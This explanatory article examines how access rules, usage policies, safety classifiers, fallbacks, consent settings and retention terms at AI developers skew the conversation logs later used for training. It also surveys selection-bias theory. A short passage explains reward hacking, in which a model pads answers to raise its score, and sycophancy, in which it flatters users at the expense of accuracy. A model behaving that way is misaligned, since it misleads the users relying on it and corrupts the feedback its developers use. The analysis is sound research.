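# How access and usage policies skew the deployment data that later trains AI models

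## How conversations with a deployed model become training data

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train later models partly on deployment data, the records of how people use the current ones. These records include prompts, answers, ratings and what users did next. They are not a random sample of what people would like to ask. An access policy limits who may use a model, for instance by country, age, price, account type or vetting. A usage policy limits what they may use it for, and the company enforces it through refusals, automatic blocks and account bans. Other rules govern which conversations the company may keep and which of those it may train on. Conclusions drawn from the remaining records are prone to selection bias, the error that arises when recorded cases differ systematically from the cases of interest.

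Developers have good reason to want records of users' conversations. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that offering its GPT-3 model to outside developers had exposed kinds of misuse it had not foreseen, including spam for dubious medical products. It also reported that existing test sets often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice. Developers also hope to benefit commercially from a "data flywheel", in which use yields data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more use.

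### From a question to a record

Suppose a pharmacologist wants to ask Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, how a peptide in snake venom lowers blood pressure and how a chemist might turn it into a drug. This is legitimate research, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a hypertension drug that scientists developed by isolating venom components that make blood pressure drop sharply.

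A user first needs an account, and eligibility can end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut out every user, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Some users also get more access than others. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, and only members of trusted access programmes get the Mythos version. According to *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI is building a similar scheme for biologists that admits select institutions with service agreements with the company. A pharmacologist who works alone would therefore not qualify, though one at a large institute might.

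A pharmacologist who studies venom may have an account and still decide not to ask a model about her work. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the usage policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Seven policies explicitly prohibited weapons content and eight prohibited medical advice, so a cautious reader could wonder whether either restriction covers venom. In a web post of the same title, Klyman adds that restrictions can dissuade people even when nobody enforces them. Anthropic discourages such questions more directly in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, where it advises against using Fable for professional biology research and warns that it bills for some biology requests that its filters stop before any answer appears. Anthropic presents the charge as a defence against coordinated attacks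 on the safeguards, but it could still deter a pharmacologist on a budget, and the logs would contain no record of the questions she decided not to send.

If she does ask, a classifier (a smaller AI system that sorts requests into permitted and restricted) reads the request before Fable answers. Anthropic names toxicology and drug design among the restricted areas, so her question will probably trigger a fallback, which automatically reroutes a flagged request to a less capable model, in this case Claude Opus 5. The log then contains her question and an answer from Opus, but none from Fable, because flagged prompts never reached Fable, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, which described the launch version.

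After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user manually switches back, so Fable's record also lacks the harmless follow-up questions asked in the meantime. The gap widens further because the classifier checks everything the model reads, including attached files and search results. A request to tidy the references in a toxicology paper could trigger the classifier.

What gets blocked also changes over time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier and in August 2026 reported about 85 per cent fewer biology fallbacks in its own testing. Before the change, even someone asking about lab results could lose Fable's answer. Afterwards most such questions got through, but professional toxicology questions still did not. Statisticians would say that the early logs had almost no coverage of biology, where coverage means that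 every kind of request of interest has some chance of entering the data. If Anthropic trained a model on those logs and later opened it to working biologists, the model would face a distribution shift, meaning that the mix of cases it had to handle would differ from the mix in its training data. OpenAI's checks work somewhat differently. OpenAI warns users of delays on some biology and cybersecurity requests and offers a retry with a faster model that may be less capable.

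Opus may still not answer her. Its own filters may block the request, or the model itself may decline, and only the second is called a "refusal" here. Whether a model refuses depends partly on wording. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested models on 38 topics with three user personas each. When the user asked directly, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8 per cent of conversations and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.8 per cent. When the user argued a position instead, the rate fell to 1 per cent or less for every model. Those conversations probed opinions, so the figures should not be applied to toxicology. Refusal also depends on chance, because models generate text with some randomness. *RAW* (2026), a paper on how users respond to refusals, uses a method that relies on the same model sometimes refusing and sometimes answering the same prompt. Because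 of these differences in wording and chance, two pharmacologists with the same question can leave different records.

She may then rephrase, press the thumbs-down button, or close the window, and her choice also affects what is recorded. *RAW* calls users' tendency to disengage after a refusal "refusal aversion" and measures it within a conversation, but does not track who abandons an account for good. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users escalate or stop interacting. If she rephrases until something works, the log will contain her successful wording, which may bear little resemblance to her original question.

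Consent comes next, and it depends heavily on the type of account. For consumer plans, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists the user's permission as one way that data can enter training. Anthropic says it does not train on data from business accounts, or from customers who reach the model through their own software, unless the customer joins a partner programme, sends feedback or otherwise opts in. A pharmacologist working under her employer's licence is therefore less likely to contribute training data than a student at home who has left training switched on.

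A company can keep conversations without training on them. Fable 5 came with a 30-day retention rule, and Anthropic promised not to train on data kept under it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Anthropic says the change affects only organisations that had arranged for it to retain nothing; it already kept consumer chats.

Finally, the developer filters what remains. Anthropic separates permitted chats from the user's identity and filters or obscures sensitive data. The usage policy can also shape this filtering. Klyman notes that developers frequently remove material relevant to prohibited requests from training data. OpenAI used its policy classifiers this way and conceded that such filtering can introduce harmful biases. Both were discussing the large text collections used in early training. For saved chats, the companies mostly describe privacy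 filters.

### What training does with the record

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, and so picks up grammar and a great deal of knowledge, including pharmacology. Post-training then shapes how it answers and acts. Anthropic, in its notice on how it trains models, describes two main kinds of post-training data: examples of appropriate answers, which the model learns to imitate, and human judgements of several answers to the same prompt.

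Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers commonly use them to train a second system, a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. The usual version gives each answer a score. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. The formula compares answers to the same prompt, so a thousand choices about holiday plans provide no direct evidence about which answers people prefer on venom, and the reward model can only extrapolate.

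The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any score that training pushes a model to raise is called a reward signal. For computer code, the signal can come from a test that the program must pass. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model raises the signal in a way its designers did not intend. If raters tend to favour long answers, for example, the model can raise its score by padding. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can arise in the same way. A pharmacologist who is wrongly convinced that a compound is safe may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with her.

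A saved conversation can enter this process in four ways, and a fallback damages each of them differently.

A developer can take only the prompt and have the new model practise on it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", without stating how many of the prompts came from users. A fallback to another model need not do much harm here. If the company may train on the conversation at all, the venom question can still be used as a prompt, whichever model answered it.

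Training a model to imitate the logged answer is riskier. The log contains either Opus's attempt or a refusal, so the model would learn to give the weaker answer or to refuse, unless someone filtered out those responses first.

Ratings are the third way conversations become training data. They are a form of preference feedback, meaning signals of which answers people like, which also includes comparisons and behaviour such as continuing a chat. At Anthropic, pressing the thumbs button also counts as submitting the conversation, even for business accounts whose chats otherwise stay out of training. Conversations collected this way come from people who were pleased or annoyed enough by an answer to rate it.

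The remaining use is to train the safety classifiers. Anthropic reserves the right to use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of policy violations, including by training models for its Safeguards team, and lists this separately from use with the user's permission. A flagged question about venom can therefore help train a classifier without adding to the assistant's knowledge of venom. It is unclear whether this happened with biology. Anthropic says that for the August retraining it rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts and developed new training data from those rules, but it does not mention user chats.

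### Missing requests, missing people and distorted ratings

The losses along this path produce three kinds of skew, and they call for different remedies.

Missing requests are kinds of question that are absent from the record even though the people who would ask them appear in it. The pharmacologist may use Fable every day for statistics and grant applications while her toxicology questions go to Opus. A developer who knows about such a gap can commission experts to write questions to fill it.

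Missing users are harder to replace than missing topics. If a user has no eligible account, the data lacks everything she would have asked, along with her language, her working habits and her standards for a good answer. The same is true if she leaves after too many refusals, or if her employer's contract keeps her chats out of training. Extra toxicology questions from a contractor would not replace everything else she would have contributed.

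Ratings can be distorted even when the data include both the request and the person who made it. If the pharmacologist gives the Opus answer a thumbs-down, she may be judging its chemistry or she may be annoyed that she did not get Fable, and the recorded rating is the same either way. Sycophancy also distorts ratings, because a sincere rating then measures whether the answer agrees with the user, when the developer wanted to measure whether it is accurate.

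None of the three shows by itself that the finished model is worse, because skewed deployment data skews a model only to the extent that training relies on it. Pre-training already covers much published toxicology, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes hiring experienced professionals to create examples of real-world knowledge work. Some gaps are also deliberate, since a company that blocks requests for help with biological weapons does not want more of them.

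### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders do not know what share of post-training prompts comes from users, and this is the number they most need. Gaps in the logs matter a great deal if users supply half of the prompts, but hardly at all if they supply one in a thousand.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must state whether they trained on user interactions, in which formats (text, images and so on) and from which services. OpenAI ticks "No" for interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself and "Yes" for its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The summary dates from the day before GPT-6 Astra's European release, when the model had few users to learn from. Anthropic ticks "Yes" to both for Opus 5 and adds that it may include data from its own employees' use of internal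 versions, though employees are quite unlike the public. Neither company says what share of its training data came from user interactions, and the Commission does not list the amount among the required details.

Even a count of chats would miss part of users' influence on a new model. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra on text written by GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so habits those models picked up from their users could pass to the new one even if no conversations were saved.

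Voluntary disclosures leave much about training data unknown. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about openness. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. One question covers a developer's five largest sources of usage data in training. Anthropic scored zero on it because the company mentioned users who had opted in but did not make clear which products they were using (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, *Anthropic Transparency Report*).

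The European summaries have drawn similar complaints. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, drew up 242 checks for grading them, 14 of which concern user data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) applied that method to Opus 5 and faulted Anthropic for not listing the services that collected the data. By August 2026 the lab had found 39 summaries and believed another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Only one of the 39 came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. For recent models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, the lab could not find even the yes-or-no answer.

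## What company terms let into training and what they keep out

So little is published about what goes into training that the best public guide is the terms of service and privacy policies that users accept. These documents show only what data a company has permission to use. A company may reserve the right to train on a conversation and never do so, and readers can't tell from the terms what share of the training data came from users.

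King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 such documents from six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon was thin, because its privacy policy did not mention AI training and they had to rely on a notice in the chatbot's interface. For the other developers, much depends on the word "may". King and colleagues assume that a company trains on chats if it writes that it "may" and does not rule it out, which goes further than the wording does. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states more plainly that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out.

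### Individual and organisational accounts

Whether company terms allow training on a user's data depends mainly on whether the user signed up individually or through an employer or school. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off by default for business, education and healthcare workspaces and for the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. API customers can opt in to share feedback, test data or whole conversations.

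Anthropic makes a similar distinction between consumer and commercial data, with consumer rules in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and commercial rules in the business version of *Is my data used for model training?*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that the company trains on data from personal Gemini accounts while the Keep Activity setting is on. Work and school accounts may fall under different terms.

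GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-hosting service, adopted a similar split in 2026 for Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train on individual subscribers' data unless they opted out. King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out at Meta and no limit on how long the company keeps chats. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) still lists Meta AI among the chatbots that collect conversations to improve their responses.

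The Meta row below describes the position in May 2025.

| Company | Account type | Trains by default? | Can the user opt out? | How long the company keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Up to 5 years with training on; 30 days with it off |
| Anthropic | Claude for Work, government, API | No | Already out, except rated chats | Up to 5 years for rated chats; otherwise depends on the contract |
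| OpenAI | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare; API | No | Already out; organisations can opt in | Depends on the organisation's settings |
| Google | Personal Gemini account | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |
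| Meta, from King and colleagues | Meta AI | Yes | No clear route | No fixed limit |
| GitHub | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes | Yes | No period announced |
| GitHub | Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | Already out | Depends on the contract |

King and colleagues object that businesses get privacy by default while consumers have to look for it. The arrangement also affects what a model can learn, because training data from consumer accounts contains less about the tools, house styles and approval procedures particular to large organisations.

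GitHub had already trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees, and it wanted individual subscribers' data to cover a wider range of uses. But it also excludes repositories (stores of project code) that enterprises own and, according to Heise's *Only with opt-out*, data from students and teachers who get Copilot Pro for free. GitHub doesn't use private code in storage, although it may collect a snippet that Copilot processes while the programmer is working on it.

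Employers can shrink the pool further. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids using personal Copilot plans on university code unless AI training is off and the user has written approval. The programmers who remain are likely to be hobbyists, freelancers and people at firms without a business licence. But GitHub's data is less selective than a chatbot's ratings in one respect. GitHub can record which suggestions a programmer accepts or modifies, so it gets preference feedback even from people who never rate a response.

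### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had opted in (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). On 28 August 2025, the company announced that it would train on these chats unless users opted out. It said the data would help future models with coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its safety systems less likely to flag harmless conversations.

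The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code, the company's coding tool, when people use it from those accounts. It does not cover Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, even when a customer reaches the API through Amazon's or Google's cloud. A student's chats are therefore excluded from training by default if she uses Claude through her university, but can be used if she pays for Pro and doesn't opt out.

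Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by 8 October whether to allow training on their chats if they wanted to keep using Claude. New users choose at sign-up. King and colleagues still class this as training by default. That fits Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), under which the company may train on chats "unless you opt out". The pop-up may matter more than that classification, because King and colleagues expect most people to leave a default alone unless someone prompts them clearly or makes changing it easy. If so, Anthropic probably got more opt-outs than it would have from a switch in a settings menu, where ChatGPT users find theirs.

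The rule applies only to chats and coding sessions that people started or resumed after accepting it. Anthropic extended retention to five years for users who allow training and kept the existing 30 days for everyone else. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* specifies that de-identified chats may stay in the training pipeline for up to five years, and that the company may take up to 30 days to erase a chat from its back-end systems after the user deletes it.

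The longer retention period is about 60 times the shorter one, and it could bring outdated data into training. In 2030, Anthropic could still hold a coding session from late 2025 in which the user broke a job into tiny steps because Claude at the time could not manage the whole thing. A later model trained on such sessions would learn from requests that people had cut down to suit a weaker model. However, Anthropic has no obligation to use everything it keeps and may well prefer recent chats.

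Opting out later also has different effects at different companies. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, when a Claude user turns training off, Anthropic stops using both her stored and new chats in future training runs, but does not remove stored chats from runs that have already begun. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations after an opt-out. GitHub likewise promises to stop collecting from then on.

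### Conversations that companies may use after an opt-out

Under its consumer terms, Anthropic will still train on a conversation after a user opts out if the user gives feedback on it or if it is flagged for safety review. ConductAtlas compared the old and new wording of the privacy policy and confirmed that both exceptions remain in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026.

Suppose the pharmacologist has opted out of training, then gives a thumbs-down to a poor answer about venom. Anthropic stores that whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The rest of her week's work, including the answers she found good but didn't rate, stays out of the training data.

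How much this tilts the overall pool depends on how many people opt out. Let o be the share of conversations that come from people who have opted out, r the share that users rate and f the share that safety systems flag. Assume that r and f are the same for everybody and that no conversation is both rated and flagged. Rated conversations then make up this fraction of everything the company may train on:

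r / (1 − o + o(r + f))

As an invented example, let r and f each be 1 per cent. If a fifth of conversations come from people who have opted out, rated conversations make up 1.2 per cent of the pool, which is a slight skew. If four-fifths do, the share rises to 4.6 per cent. If everyone has opted out, half the pool is rated conversations and the other half is flagged ones.

An older version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for customers in the United Kingdom ruled out training on non-public material, except feedback and flagged conversations. The 2025 change allowed training on ordinary chats, which took away some of consumers' privacy but probably made the permitted data more representative of them. Business accounts still resemble the old arrangement, because Anthropic can normally train on a conversation only if somebody rates it. An organisation's owner can prevent even that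 by disabling the rating button.

Under its consumer terms, Anthropic may use flagged conversations for safety research as well as for training safety filters, and that research could include work on Claude itself. The flagged sample from people who have opted out consists of suspected misuse, so it includes false alarms and omits misuse that the existing filters didn't detect. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the filters' scores for up to seven.

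Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the company introduced the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In November 2026 the company began testing a way to detect sophisticated misuse that is compatible with zero data retention, according to its *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026). Anthropic may again retain no conversations from organisations that adopt it.

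OpenAI and Google also have exceptions. Like Anthropic, OpenAI may train on the whole of a conversation that a user has rated, whatever her settings. It may also use sessions in Daybreak, a vetted-access programme for cybersecurity work, even if the member has turned training off on a personal account. When a user with Keep Activity off sends Google feedback, Google also receives the last 24 hours of her chats. She will have had no strong feelings about some of those chats, so Google's sample may be a little less skewed towards strong reactions, though it still comes only from people who send feedback. Google also says that its Gemini settings do not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data for improving its services.

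A developer that knew which groups were under-represented could give their conversations extra weight. Anthropic's privacy measures make this harder to do with user ratings. According to the consumer version of *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates feedback from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with their other conversations.

### Who opts out

There is very little evidence on who opts out. King and colleagues write that most users stick with the default, but they base this on general research about defaults, not on counts of chatbot users. They also criticise the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think plays on users' guilt. If they are right, the few people who opt out will be unusually careful about privacy or following instructions like those at Washington State. Lawyers and doctors have an obvious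 reason to opt out, so their questions are plausibly scarce in the training data, but nobody can confirm this from the terms.

People can also keep a single conversation out of training. OpenAI and Google do not train on temporary chats, and Anthropic does not train on incognito chats even when the user has training switched on. Someone who is happy to share her spreadsheets may switch to one of these modes to ask about a rash or a divorce. The training data then includes her other chats but not those questions, and the topics most likely to be missing are those people find embarrassing or painful.

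Deleting a conversation can also keep it out of training. Anthropic says it will not use deleted conversations in future training. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. A user may therefore delete a chat too late to withdraw it.

### Age and country

Anthropic requires consumer users to be at least 18, and since July 2026 it has reserved the right to check their age or identity, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. People under 18 are therefore missing from its consumer data, except those who get round the rule, but the consumer product isn't meant for them either.

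In 2025 King and colleagues found that Microsoft let teenagers use its Copilot chatbot (a separate product from GitHub's) but did not train on the conversations of signed-in users under 18. Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Meta and OpenAI allowed teenagers and described no special treatment for them, so the researchers inferred that both probably trained on their chats by default. OpenAI now lets a parent manage the training setting on a linked teenager's account, so whether that teenager's chats are used for training depends on the parent's view of privacy.

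Country restrictions can keep people from using a product at all. Anthropic permits the use of Claude only in places covered by its supported regions policy, so people elsewhere who follow the rules leave no conversations to select from. Europeans can use most of these products, but whether companies may train on what they write is disputed. EU law requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Companies usually choose "legitimate interest", which lets them proceed without consent unless people's rights outweigh the company's interest. GitHub relies on it to develop AI with the data of European and British users, and Google relies on it to improve its models with Gemini chats.

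Companies also argue that Europeans benefit from being in the data. In a passage quoted by King and colleagues, Microsoft told its users that more diverse conversations would help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after its main EU regulator, the Irish Data Protection Commission, asked it to. Meta said at the time that without local material it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product.

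The Austrian privacy group noyb, which had filed complaints in 11 countries, replied that Meta could train on Europeans' data if it asked for their consent. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interest could justify training AI models without consent, but only after a case-by-case test. Meta went ahead with training on adults' public posts and their questions to Meta AI in May 2025, after making it easier to object, among other changes.

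Meta's point about quality is plausible, since a model trained on little everyday Greek will probably be worse at it. But this doesn't mean Meta needed data from everyone who failed to object, because volunteers would also have supplied Greek, although they might not have been typical Greeks. Measuring the loss would require training two models that differed only in whether they included the European data, and comparing them in European languages. Most of the disputed material was social media posts, so even a clear result would reveal little about the effect of leaving out Europeans' chats.

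### Training on a rival's answers

When a company lacks certain users, its competitors' terms restrict it from filling the gap with conversations people have had with the competitors' models. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic forbids using its consumer services to develop competing products, and explicitly includes training AI models. OpenAI can still train new models on text from its own older ones, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, but a rival with few users in Brazil cannot make up the shortfall by collecting Brazilians' chats with ChatGPT.

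Some conversations can still reach the open web. King and colleagues report that OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared, then dropped the feature after a public backlash. They found that Amazon also posted shared chats where search engines could index them, with the user's name removed. Any developer that gathers training text from the open web could collect these pages, and its model would then learn from conversations that users had thought worth sharing.

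## What theory predicts when a system selects its own data

Filters, contracts and privacy settings each keep some conversations out of training, and their effects multiply. Statisticians and computer scientists worked out many of the consequences while studying bail hearings, bank loans and news recommendations. Their results cover the middle of the loop, from selection to retraining to the next round of users. These are theorems and small simulations, so they can show that a loop would drift under certain assumptions, but not that any company's models have drifted.

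### Reweighting and coverage

Suppose requests of type x make up a fraction p(x) of everything people want to ask, and each has a probability s(x) of reaching the training data. The share of type x in the data is then

q(x) = p(x)s(x) / Σ p(z)s(z)

where the sum covers every type of request z. If s is the same for every type, it cancels out and the data match demand, even if the company keeps only one conversation in a thousand. The skew comes entirely from differences in s.

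In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 requests come from professional biology. Blocks remove 60 per cent of the biology requests and 5 per cent of the rest. Business contracts then exclude 75 per cent of the remaining biology requests and 40 per cent of the others. The biology figure is higher because most professional biologists work under an employer's licence.

| Stage | Professional biology | Everything else | Biology's share |
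|---|---|---|---|
| Requests people make | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Left after blocks | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Left after business exclusions | 10 | 513 | 1.9% |
| Overall chance of reaching the data | 0.10 | 0.57 | |

Biology makes up a tenth of demand but 10 of the 523 records, or about 1.9 per cent. With either rule alone, its share would have been about 4.4 or 4.5 per cent.

A developer who knows s(x) can undo this by counting each record 1/s(x) times. Each biology record then counts ten times and each of the others about 1.75 times, which restores the original 100 and 900. This method, called inverse probability weighting, adds no information about biology. Ten conversations now represent a hundred, so if one of them comes from an unusual biologist, it also counts ten times.

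The method fails when s(x) is zero. If the filter blocks all 100 biology requests, there are no biology records to reweight, and the weight would be one divided by zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses the term "positivity" for the requirement that every case has some chance of selection, which is the same condition as coverage. Its example is New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. No amount of bail data from the state would then show how these defendants behave when released, so a model trained on the other defendants could only extrapolate.

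Whether coverage holds depends on how finely the developer divides the requests. In the example, biology requests overall have a 10 per cent chance of reaching the data. But suppose the 60 blocked requests were all about toxicology and the 40 that got through were all about plant genetics. Weighting would bring biology back to a tenth of the data, but the data would still contain no toxicology questions, and a developer who checked only biology's total share would miss the gap. Weighting is valid only if, within each type, the chance of being recorded is unrelated to what the developer wants to learn. Safety filters violate this condition by design because they select by content.

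Ordinary testing can miss the resulting errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 83,311 reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers decided which reports to investigate, and whether the authorities later removed the child from home was known only for investigated cases. The researchers also made a partly artificial version of the data in which workers were right to dismiss the cases they confidently dismissed. In this version, a model trained on the investigated cases did badly on the dismissed ones, and tests confined to investigated cases did not reveal this. With the real records, the model's predictions for confidently dismissed cases largely matched the workers' decisions. A model can therefore extrapolate well to cases outside the selected data, but a developer can't use that data alone to check whether it has.

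De-Arteaga and colleagues addressed this by treating the experts' decision as correct wherever the experts almost always agreed. A chatbot developer could similarly train the next model to decline whatever a safety filter nearly always blocks. That might suit questions about building weapons, but it would also have taught the next model the mistakes of Fable 5's launch filter, which blocked even questions about lab results. De-Arteaga and colleagues left for future work the cases where experts share a bias.

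### Outcomes of refused cases

A bank that turns down a loan applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. If the bank wrongly believes that self-employed people are bad risks, it lends to none of them and collects no evidence that it was wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studies the same problem in bail decisions, where a court must release a defendant to learn whether she would return for trial.

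When a chatbot refuses a question, its developer doesn't see what the user would have done with an answer. If Fable answers the pharmacologist's venom question, Anthropic may see a rating, a correction or a follow-up about dosage. After a refusal, Anthropic sees at most how she reacted, and can't tell from the log whether an answer would have been accurate or useful to her, or whether she would have misused it.

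Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called "contraction" that uses disagreement between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, so the lenient judge's records include outcomes that the strict judge's lack. AI companies have a rough equivalent. Since Mythos 5.1 differs from Fable 5.1 only in its safeguards, its logs could include the outcomes of answering questions that Fable's filter blocks. The comparison would be imperfect, because the vetted users of Mythos may differ greatly from the people whose questions Fable blocks. It also wouldn't cover questions that every version refuses.

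The problem affects evaluation as well as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system often come from the decision process the developer hopes to improve. For example, a new chatbot could score well on last year's logs partly because the filter in use then removed the hard questions.

Computer scientists call a sharper version of this problem "apple tasting", after *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000). A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. It makes a mistake if it tastes a rotten apple or discards a good one, but it can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it.

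Suppose there are endless varieties of apple and only one is good. A learner that is told after each apple whether it was good can discard every apple until it throws away a good one, then remember that variety, making only one mistake. If it finds out only by tasting, a learner that discards everything will never discover the good variety, so it must sometimes taste apples that it expects to be rotten. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that in such cases the unavoidable number of mistakes grows in proportion to the square root of the number of apples it is offered.

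They also report a formula from the 2000 paper that gives a sense of scale. If a learner with full feedback wrongly tastes at most A apples and wrongly discards at most B, then a learner with one-sided feedback can keep its expected mistakes over T apples to at most

A + 2√(TB)

Here A is 0 and B is 1, so over 10,000 apples the limit rises from one mistake to 200.

If only one variety is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it bites into a rotten apple, so it again makes just one mistake, even with one-sided feedback. A system that starts out permissive therefore discovers its errors in normal operation, without the experimentation that an initially strict system needs.

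For a safety filter, experimenting means answering some requests that the filter would normally stop. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* proposes methods that balance what such experiments teach against the mistakes they risk. One of these methods measures how uncertain the filter is about each request. A company could reasonably experiment with questions about lab results, but not with requests for help making a nerve agent, where one wrong answer could be far worse than a thousand needless refusals. The standard theory doesn't account for this difference because it counts every mistake equally.

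People also adapt to the filter. *Strategic Apple Tasting*, by Harris, Podimata and Wu, studies one-sided feedback when applicants can change what they submit to win approval, which resembles a user rewording her question until the model answers. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses which case to judge next, as a developer might when working through saved prompts, but still gets no feedback on the cases it rejects.

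Chatbot developers have one advantage over apple tasters and banks, because a blocked prompt often stays in the log, where an expert can judge whether it was harmless without anyone having to answer it. An apple taster has to taste the apple to find out whether it is good. The expert's judgment can therefore correct a filter that is too strict, although it won't show how well the model would have answered.

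### Users who don't come back

The selection formula takes demand as fixed. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, allowed it to respond to the model. In their account, each group of users changes from one round of training to the next according to

next round's users = current users × retention + new arrivals

where retention is the fraction who stay. The group stops changing when departures equal arrivals. If U is the size at which this happens, r the retention rate and b the number of arrivals, then U = Ur + b, which gives U = b / (1 − r).

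Suppose 90 people from a larger group and 10 from a smaller one arrive each round. The larger group has a retention rate of 0.9 and the smaller one 0.5, perhaps because the model refuses them more often. The larger group settles at 90 / 0.1 = 900 users and the smaller at 10 / 0.5 = 20. The smaller group then makes up a tenth of the newcomers but only 20 of 920 users, or 2.2 per cent. Much of the decline happens early: if both groups start with a single round's arrivals, the smaller group's share falls from 10 per cent to 3.1 per cent after ten more rounds.

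User loss also adds to the effect of selection. If the smaller group consists of biologists who each ask one biology question, and the chances of reaching the data are the same as in the table, only 2 of 515 records (0.4 per cent) concern biology, compared with 1.9 per cent when nobody leaves.

In that example the retention rates never change. Hashimoto and colleagues made them depend on the model's errors, which creates a feedback loop. A shrinking group supplies less data, so the next model works less well for it and more of its members leave. The researchers simulated two groups of equal size, each with 1,000 arrivals per round, whose members left in proportion to the classifier's errors. One rule worked well for both groups, but each group also had a rule that worked slightly better for it and was right only half the time for the other.

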